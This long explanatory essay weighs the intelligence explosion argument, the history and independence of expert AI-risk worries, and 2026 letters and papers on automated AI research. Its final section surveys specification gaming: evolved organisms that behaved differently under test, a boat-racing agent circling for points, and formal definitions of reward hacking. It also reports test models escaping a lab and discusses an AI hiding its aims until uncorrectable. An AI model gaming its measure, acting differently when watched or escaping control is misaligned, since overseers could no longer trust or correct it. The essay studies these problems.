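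The main reply is that diminishing returns do not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, because the machines would also be doing the research. Suppose that each doubling of an AI system's research ability takes one and a half times as much work as the last. The system works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only three quarters as long. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together would take another three years. That is impossible in practice, so something else would have to stop the process. The doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as much work as the last. If each takes three times as much work, for example, each also takes one and a half times as long, and there is no explosion.

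The increase in research effort in Thorstad's example, Moore's law, is well below that factor. Effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. Ideas did become harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent an explosion if researchers had multiplied as fast as transistors. The evidence for software is less clear. Estimates in 2024 by the economic modellers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho for several kinds of program fell on both sides of the threshold.

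The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* says that falling research productivity would seem to severely undercut forecasts of explosive growth. It also gives Erdil and Besiroglu's answer, that growth can still accelerate if returns diminish slowly enough. Some of Thorstad's critics add that a huge number of AI researchers might be enough, even if none of them was many times more intelligent than a person. That answers Thorstad's point about transistors fairly well.

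Thorstad argues only that supporters of the intelligence explosion haven't met the burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible. His points about bottlenecks and physical limits seem stronger than the one about ideas, since a machine that designs chips brilliantly still has to wait for somebody to build the factory. His argument also doesn't rely on the history of the idea, so a reader can accept it without knowing anything about the Extropians.

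### The feedback premise in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its new R&D Automation Index to estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the first. The company gains if customers think Claude is capable, although it has also called for the industry to slow down.

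Outsiders have found less. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that judging what counts as a good result is still a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found something similar in ordinary programming, where AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, "AI boosts worker productivity", September 2026).

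Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks helps to interpret Anthropic's 26%. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, the whole would go about 35% faster. If Claude did 90% of the work instantly, the whole would go ten times faster. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, so both Thorstad and his critics should expect a modest effect now.

The feedback premise also requires that better models produce still larger or faster improvements, which nobody has shown. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, roughly fits that trend. An intelligence explosion should eventually make the index rise faster. But models released this summer benefited little from the research that Claude led in August, and the index has no natural unit, so its steady rise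 is weak evidence that progress is steady.

### Ties to eugenics and transhumanism

Turing had one connection with the Eugenics Society, through his employer. In 1948 he wrote a report on intelligent machinery for the National Physical Laboratory, whose director was Sir Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of Charles Darwin. Galton Darwin later became president of the Eugenics Society, immediately before Julian Huxley. Galton Darwin dismissed the report as a schoolboy's essay, and it was not published until after Turing's death. Nobody seems to have found any sign that Turing himself was interested in eugenics.

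Wiener was a friend of J. B. S. Haldane, who was interested in eugenics. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he argued that sending a person by telegraph was possible in principle, which anticipates the transhumanist hope of uploading minds. But his article in *Science* does not rely on this idea. Good seems to have had no comparable connections, except that he was a statistician and used methods that Galton and Pearson had helped develop. His father had fled the pogroms in Poland.

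Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, is a less clear-cut case. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, credits him with the warning that a program told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Bostrom's 2002 example, in which a machine converts the solar system into a calculating device, is almost the same.

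Minsky was also close to the transhumanists. He wrote the foreword to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a nanotechnology book they admired, and advised Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. In 1994 he wrote in *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. In 2002 he accepted research money from Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender, who according to the *New York Times* was interested in transhumanism and hoped to spread his own genes by fathering many children. Taking the money does not show that Minsky shared that plan. But he can't count as an outsider to the movement, and since the textbook doesn't date his warning, it is hard to say whether he gave it before he met the transhumanists.

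The other three men pass the independence test, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be, because Turing and Good talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, and Turing and Wiener both cite Butler. Wiener's view is the most independent, since he based it on a working program.

### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom added

The table compares the main steps of the modern argument with the earlier texts.

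| Step in the modern argument | Where it appears before 1970 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people | Turing, Good | Evidence that it was close |
| A machine pursues a goal nobody intended | Wiener | Why greater intelligence would not correct the goal |
| It gathers resources and resists shutdown | Hardly at all | A general reason to expect this |
| People cannot stop it | Turing, Wiener | The idea that it might hide its aims |
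| Humanity dies out | Good's 1959 lecture, in a sentence | An argument for ranking this above other problems |

Yudkowsky and Bostrom supplied much of the right-hand column. Yudkowsky contributed the idea that intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Bostrom added that a machine might behave well while it was weak and stop once nobody could correct it, and he gave reasons for ranking the prevention of extinction above everything else. In one summary, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. Unlike Butler's account of machines as evolutionary rivals, this explanation does not depend on rivalry.

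Reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) called it "markedly more up-to-date, clear, rigorous, and comprehensive" than earlier work. He later took a job at Bostrom's institute, but readers who compare the book with Good's paragraph will probably agree with him.

Yudkowsky's community does not seem to have copied everything from its predecessors. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* points out a strong overlap between Wiener's article and the site's own discussions. Its author was struck by the overlap, which mildly supports the view that at least some members reached the same idea without reading Wiener. Turing, Wiener and Good offer no such support for the claim that a machine would gather resources and resist shutdown, which Steve Omohundro and Bostrom later developed into a general thesis.

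## Russell, Hinton and Bengio: how independently did they reach the worry?

Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the best-known living computer scientists, and all three warn that AI might cause human extinction. People who share the worry cite them to show that it has spread well beyond the transhumanists. Critics can reply that all three got it from the transhumanists. The worry has two parts, that machines may soon surpass people and that people would then be unable to control them, and the three could have reached one part more independently than the other.

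### Russell

Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, the textbook from which a large share of AI students learn the subject. The first edition, in 1995, closed with a section called "What if we do succeed?", which raised the possibility of bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In the third edition, in 2010, Russell and Norvig discussed whether AI might mean the end of the human race, and cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell acknowledges that in 2010 the people who worried about superhuman AI were mostly outsiders to the field, and recalls that by 2013 he thought the issue might be the most important question facing humanity.

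Russell's own work also gave him reasons to worry. In 1998 he had proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what somebody wants by watching what they do. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he explained why writing the goal down is risky. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those. For example, a manager who has £100 to divide between output and safety equipment, and whose bonus depends only on output, earns the largest bonus by spending nothing on safety.

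Russell's observation is close to Wiener's bottle factory example, and Russell quotes Wiener in his book. Anyone can check the reasoning without caring about posthumans. But it shows only that a system may choose a bad plan. The plan becomes a catastrophe if the system is capable enough to carry it out against people's wishes, and the observation doesn't show that such a system is coming.

Russell has close ties to the movement. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that pays for much of effective altruism's work on AI, gave about $5.6 million to start his Center for Human-Compatible AI. He also advises the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The grant came three years after he changed his mind, so it can't explain the change, though it gives him a reason to keep his new view.

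### Hinton

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

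Hinton's main reason for worry came from his own research. While trying to design computers that would use as little power as the brain, he came to think that ordinary digital computers have an advantage the brain can't match. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then combine what they have learned by sharing the changes to their connections, whereas people have to explain things to one another. Bengio takes up this argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* and puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a model with a trillion 16-bit connections would take about 13,000 years.

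Hinton also told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 holds hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth of the brain's connections, so it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. This argument is weaker, because GPT-4 was also trained on thousands of times more text than any person could read, and a worse algorithm might do as well with that much more data.

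Hinton had met the argument about control much earlier. In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian reported in *The New Yorker* on a conversation between Hinton and Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He said he thought the situation was hopeless because political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He also said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, apart from babies controlling their mothers. He was still working on AI because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

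Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was mostly about how soon AI would surpass human intelligence, and his expertise is a good reason to listen to him on that. He has less to offer on whether people could control such AI. His remark about babies controlling their mothers is an analogy, and Omohundro and Bostrom had already made his other main point, that getting more control helps with almost any goal.

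Hinton seems never to have held a paid post in the movement, and he worked for the University of Toronto and Google. But the movement was citing him in its defence before he had decided that the matter was urgent. The software developer Maciej Cegłowski had suggested judging people who fear superintelligence partly by how odd they look from outside, and MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered with a list of ten reputable researchers, including Russell and Hinton. The list also included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who has since dismissed the fears.

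### Bengio

Bengio has given the fullest account of how he came to worry about AI. He started his research career in 1986 and for most of it thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. Bengio says he understood its argument about misalignment intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good path and that the danger was far off.

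OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to TIME, Bengio had a "visceral" reaction and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In his own, slightly less dramatic account, he first looked for the program's failures and found some, then grew more and more impressed over a month or two. GPT-4 reasoned better than ChatGPT, probably without any change in its basic design. This was evidence against the argument in his own papers that such systems lacked an essential ingredient for deliberate reasoning.

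In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio reports that he cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. He gave the new range 95% confidence there and 90% in the other essay, so it is best read as an informed guess. He started reading more about AI safety only after this change, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

By then he was certainly in touch with people from the movement. He thanks David Krueger, a former doctoral student at his institute who had worried about extinction for years. He also borrows a comparison with the atomic physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi from Allan Dafoe, who founded an AI governance centre inside Bostrom's institute.

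However, part of his argument differs from Bostrom's. In the FAQ he asks readers for four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a medium-sized company can afford.
- B: given A, somebody will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
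- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)). If every probability is 50%, which is only an illustration, the risk is about 19%. If C is impossible, so that no machine ever acquires a goal that nobody gave it, the risk is still 12.5%, or two thirds as large. Critics of the standard argument usually dispute the step about unintended goals, which Bengio's version doesn't need. But his version does depend on strong AI becoming cheap, and on defences failing against an attacker who may have no better AI than the defenders.

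His politics are also unlike the Extropians'. In the FAQ he cites Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and complains that a small group, often white men from rich countries, controls AI. He wrote that he would really like somebody to convince him there is no need to worry. He had a motive to reject the worry, because it meant that his life's work might be harmful, though people can also come to enjoy warning of disaster.

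Bengio's funding is harder to interpret. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million for safety research to his institute and colleagues at McGill University. Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reports that his new organisation has nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Fortune (2020) reports that Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre and gave money to Bostrom's institute. By his own account, Bengio still thought the danger remote for five years after the 2017 grant, which suggests that money from this circle was not enough to persuade him. Since 2025 he has depended on these donors much more, so what he says now deserves slightly more caution than what he said in 2023.

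### Five readers of one book

How much should agreement among such experts change an outsider's mind? Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An expert who looks into it has a 60% chance of becoming convinced if it is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. One convinced expert then raises the outsider's estimate to 25%.

As with the engineers at the dam, the outsider can multiply the likelihood ratios if the five made separate observations, but not if one read a book and the other four believed him.

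More realistically, all five read the book and check it. They would catch an ordinary mistake. But perhaps there is a 10% chance that, if the danger isn't real, the book contains a mistake so subtle that experts find it as convincing as the truth. The combined ratio can then never exceed 10, however many experts read the book.

| How the five came to agree | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance the danger is real |
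|---|---|---|
| Each made a separate observation | 243 | 96% |
| Each read and checked the same book | about 10 | about 52% |
| One read the book and four trusted him | 3 | 25% |

Nobody knows the real percentages, but the comparison helps to place the three researchers. On how soon machines might surpass people, Hinton and Bengio are somewhere between the top two rows. Both drew on decades of work with neural networks, but they watched the same few programs improve, and Bengio credits Hinton for part of his reasoning. On control, they and Russell are mostly in the middle row, because they examined an argument that other people had put to them. Russell's point about neglected variables moves him up a little.

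The critics are therefore partly right that mainstream researchers absorbed the idea from the movement. All three knew the argument from people in or near the movement before they acted on it. But if exposure alone had persuaded them, Hinton would have become alarmed around 2015 and Bengio by 2019. Both became alarmed only after they saw programs do things they had thought were decades away. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that he and most AI researchers had not expected ChatGPT's abilities so soon.

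A critic could still say that the worry became respectable in 2023 and that well-known men followed one another. I think this is the better objection, and neither Hinton's nor Bengio's account rules it out. In the same essay, Bengio mentions that the three most cited experts in AI are now worried. The third is presumably Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was Hinton's doctoral student, so the three had ties to one another.

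### LeCun's dissent

LeCun belongs to the same circle as Hinton and Bengio. He was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. In 2015 all three signed a mild open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for research on keeping AI beneficial. LeCun saw the same programs as they did in 2023 but thinks the fear of extinction is badly mistaken.

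Yann LeCun argues that language models are not close to human intelligence because they learn from text and have little understanding of the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. That is some fifty times as much as the text used to train the largest models. But most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children born blind still grow up to be as intelligent as others.

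He also says that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, whereas orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary and have little interest in dominating others. This is a good reply to people who imagine machines as jealous rivals, but it is less effective against Russell's argument, in which a badly instructed machine gets in people's way because of the task it was given.

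Finally, he expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by building in objectives and guardrails. He says it would have been pointless to worry about the safety of jet airliners in 1925. Bengio answers that nobody can yet describe a method for controlling a system smarter than its makers, and that with such high stakes people should have strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who are worried. Much of the disagreement is about where that burden lies, and none of these men's technical knowledge settles it.

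LeCun has interests too. He worked for Meta from 2013 to 2025 and then founded a company to build a different kind of AI, so he gains if people think language models are a dead end. But he held these views for years before that, and other prominent computer scientists agree with him. Melanie Mitchell joined him in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Slightly fewer of the audience thought AI was an existential threat after the debate than before it. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who started Google's deep-learning project, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

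A list of only Russell, Hinton and Bengio selects experts who agree. In the example above, an expert who looks into the danger and remains unconvinced has a likelihood ratio of one half (40% against 80%). If all the experts have separate observations, five convinced ones would raise the chance that the danger is real from 10% to 96%, but adding five unconvinced ones would bring it down to about 46%. Surveys are therefore a better guide than famous names, although they have their own biases.

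### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As the podcast Obsolete recounts, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed it. Hinton and Bengio came first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading companies. Russell also signed, but LeCun did not.

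The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the risk at one in a thousand and people who put it at nine in ten could both sign it. The signatures are good evidence that the worry had become respectable among senior researchers, but poor evidence of how large the danger is. Open Philanthropy had funded the organisers, and many of the signatories already knew one another.

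It is odd for company heads to say that their own products could kill everyone. Some critics think they wanted to make the products sound powerful or to invite rules that smaller rivals could not afford. If they would have signed whether or not they believed the claim, an outsider can learn nothing from their signatures. But that is no reason to dismiss the signatures of professors who have no company.

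### The employees' letter of July 2026

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories in one early count, all employees of leading AI companies. It says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't mention extinction.

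Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, where LeCun used to work, also signed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also mentions staff from Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

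The signatories disagreed about a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google, according to The Decoder, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears extinction from AI and praised the letter, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The 1,171 signatories therefore shouldn't all be counted as believers in AI existential risk.

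These people know more than outsiders about what the newest systems can do, but their 1,171 opinions are far from independent. They work for a handful of companies, and the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Some of the companies also share social circles with the movement, since Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round.

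Their claim to be close to automating AI research makes their companies look valuable, so outsiders should discount it. Their request for a way to slow down is less obviously in their interest, because many of them own shares that would probably lose value. But a slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect whoever was already ahead, and Gold reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

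### The paper of September 2026

More than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on 28 September 2026 about what happens if AI automates AI research. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. HotNews.ro (2026), a Romanian news site, noted that LeCun did not take part.

According to GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now do the most advanced AI research. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help to build better successors. This argument adds a number to Good's feedback premise. Hinton and his co-authors think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, and that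 years of progress might take months or less.

They are more cautious than the headlines. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they call an intelligence explosion far from certain, and that limited computing power, long training runs, diminishing returns or hard-to-automate work could prevent it. They treat extinction as the extreme case of a loss of control. They ask governments to place auditors inside the companies, prepare ways to limit the speed of development and make emergency plans.

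The authors have more varied backgrounds than the early writers on AI risk, but there is still a good deal of overlap, including GovAI, the centre Dafoe founded at Bostrom's institute, and the longtermist philosopher Hilary Greaves, who is also an author. Some of the central evidence isn't independent either. Stan reports that the paper relies on Anthropic's self-reported figures for how much of its work AI does, and adding twenty signatures does not verify those figures.

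Andrew Barto and Eric Horvitz are more informative names. Barto helped to found reinforcement learning and shared a Turing Award for it with Richard Sutton. Sutton also expects AI to succeed humanity, but he thinks people should accept this and prepare for it, so he and Barto seem to disagree more about values than about machines. In 2009 Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, convened a panel of AI researchers that was sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. He would probably not have signed then, so his signature should move an outsider more than that of Clark, who had been warning about advanced AI for years and whose company supplied the figures.

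## Specification gaming: a finding made by people with no stake in the debate

Anyone can check one premise of the argument about AI without relying on Hinton's or Horvitz's signature. Programs that learn by trial and error sometimes score well on the measure their designers chose while failing at what the designers wanted. AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Wiener warned of it in 1960 with little more evidence than a checkers program. Many people have run into it since, mostly while trying to get something else to work.

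### How the score and the goal come apart

A designer's goal is usually too hard or too slow to measure directly, so the system maximises a proxy score instead. Proxies are rarely perfect, so an option's score usually differs from its true value to the designer. Searching for the highest score therefore favours options whose scores are too high, and the more options the system tries, the larger the overestimate it is likely to find.

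The designer can still gain, though less than the score suggested. If true values and errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, on average half of the winning option's lead over a typical one is real and half is error.

Things go wrong when raising the score uses up something the real goal needs. Suppose a company uses an AI system to answer customers' requests for help. The company wants solved problems (R) but counts closed requests (R′). The system works 480 minutes a day, and it needs 24 minutes to solve a problem but only 2 minutes to close a request without solving anything.

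| Minutes spent solving problems | Minutes spent only closing requests | Requests closed (proxy) | Problems solved (true goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 360 | 120 | 75 | 15 |
| 240 | 240 | 130 | 10 |
| 0 | 480 | 240 | 0 |

A system that maximises closed requests ends up in the bottom row. The company might not expect this, because the numbers of closed and solved requests were equal until the system first closed an unsolved one. Until then, any improvement in solving problems had raised both numbers.

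### Falling creatures and a circling bicycle

In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked for the computer maker Thinking Machines, published a method for producing animated creatures without designing each one by hand. He let creatures made of blocks breed in a simulated world and kept the ones that did best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes his first attempt to breed creatures that could move across land. He measured each creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped for limbs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

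Sims's swimmers exploited errors in the simulated physics. Some twitched small body parts very fast, which made the errors add up to free energy. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a reel of bloopers showing such "unexpected methods of cheating", which Sims seems to have found funny.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm taught a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They worked at the Niels Bohr Institute, a physics institute in Copenhagen. They used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which a trainer rewards small steps towards the desired behaviour. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

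Randløv was interested in AI, but she doesn't sound like an Extropian. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a popular article in Danish, she says that building intelligence must be possible because nature has done it. She contrasts this with the search for anti-gravity, time travel and eternal life.

### The theorem on reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Their answer is a bonus of the form

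F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the situation before a step and s′ is the situation after it. The potential Φ assigns each situation a number chosen by the designer. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count for less.

For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres and let γ be 1. Riding 10 metres closer earns 10 points and riding 10 metres away loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing. If the rule rewards only approach, a circle that includes 10 metres of approach earns 10 points, and a hundred laps earn 1,000.

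The general proof is short. Over a whole ride, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels, then γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. If the ride goes on indefinitely and γ is less than 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the ride started, so the bonus cannot change which way of riding is best. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse course of action score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment.

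The theorem removes one kind of gaming completely, but it takes the main reward as given. If that reward counts closed requests but the company wants problems solved, a well-chosen bonus will only help the system close requests sooner.

The paper is about helping programs learn, and Russell co-wrote it well over a decade before he changed his mind about superhuman AI. Lecturers still use the bicycle example as a warning. Slides from Brown University (2024) pair it with a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball and may therefore touch it repeatedly instead of scoring.

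### Anecdotes from evolutionary computing

Researchers who breed programs, as Sims did, used to swap these stories at conferences. Lehman and his co-authors asked for them on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32. They say that most researchers had seen such results as a frustrating distraction and had not written them up. They also think that a gap between what people meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common surprise in their field. These are some of their cases:

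| What the researchers wanted | What they measured | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts numbers | Whether the output was in order | A program that returned an empty list |
| Programs that produce a target text | Difference from files holding the target | A program that deleted the files, which gave it and its rivals perfect scores |
| A better set of lenses | Optical performance | A design with a lens more than 20 metres thick |
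| A stable arrangement of carbon atoms | Energy, according to a physics model | All the atoms at a single point |
| A good player of five-in-a-row | Games won | Moves so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed |

Charles Ofria's is the case that most resembles present fears about AI. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to reproduce when given the test's inputs. When he randomised the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed the test. He eventually solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates down each line of descent. The organisms had no intentions, but deleting the fast ones was enough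 to breed others that behaved differently under test.

The collection contains cases chosen because they were striking, so it doesn't show how often gaming happens. Researchers usually fixed the problem by changing the measure, although the physicists who wanted carbon structures gave up after a second impossible result. One organiser, Jeff Clune, later co-wrote a 2024 paper with Hinton and Bengio about extreme risks from AI. But more than 50 researchers contributed, and several of the cases date from the 1990s.

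### The same problem among people

Two scholars described the human version in 1975, apparently without knowing of each other's work. In "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr gave the example of universities, which hope for good teaching but reward research. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England writing about the money supply, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually phrase it as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

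People who game a target usually understand it. Some universities, for instance, have turned down very well-qualified applicants to look more selective. Sims's creatures exploited his measure without understanding anything. So a flawed measure and a process that favours high scores are enough to cause the problem, even without intelligence or bad motives.

Judged by independence, specification gaming is the best evidence in the argument about AI. A graphics programmer, a management scholar, a central bank economist and two researchers at a physics institute made separate observations in different fields, and few of them were thinking about superintelligence. They are like the experts in the top row of the earlier example, who did not read the same book.

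### Who turned the cases into a safety argument

The people who assembled these cases into an argument about safety did have a stake in the debate. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which listed reward hacking among five practical research problems. They wrote about accidents with ordinary systems, such as cleaning robots, and said that people could see the point without invoking extreme scenarios.

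Later that year Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players. Amodei and Clark later helped found Anthropic, so this famous example did come from people involved in the debate.

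Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, started a public list of examples of specification gaming in 2018. In 2020 she and her colleagues published an overview that did much to popularize the term.

Someone compiling a list can mislead by choosing what to include. A list of gamed objectives leaves out the programs that did what their designers wanted, so it can't show how common gaming is, just as a list of plane crashes can't show how safe flying is. But Krakovna had no influence over whether Sims's creatures fell over. Like a salesman who hands over samples of his concrete, she lets others check her evidence, since anyone can trace an entry back to the person who reported it.

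### Skalse's definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

In other words, it is possible to do better on the proxy and worse in reality.

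Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the owner's benefit from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no switch between sets of rooms can raise the proxy while lowering the owner's benefit, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

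This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both measures. Cleaning the whole house 45% of the time and nothing the rest of the time earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.35 for the owner. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning only the attic higher, although the gamble is better for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. Unhackable here means that switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. Limiting the system to policies that score nearly as well as possible does not help, because average reward is linear in how often the system takes each action in each situation, so a designer can't change the ranking of a few policies without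 disturbing others.

If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy usually exists. Skalse and his co-authors first claimed this for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the claim by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that ranks one above the other must either match the true reward's ranking or reverse it.

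David Krueger, a co-author, is among those who worry about extinction, but readers can check the proof themselves. The definition is very strict because a proxy counts as hackable even if no learning program would ever find the policy that exploits it. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They accept that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that, as of 2022, people had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

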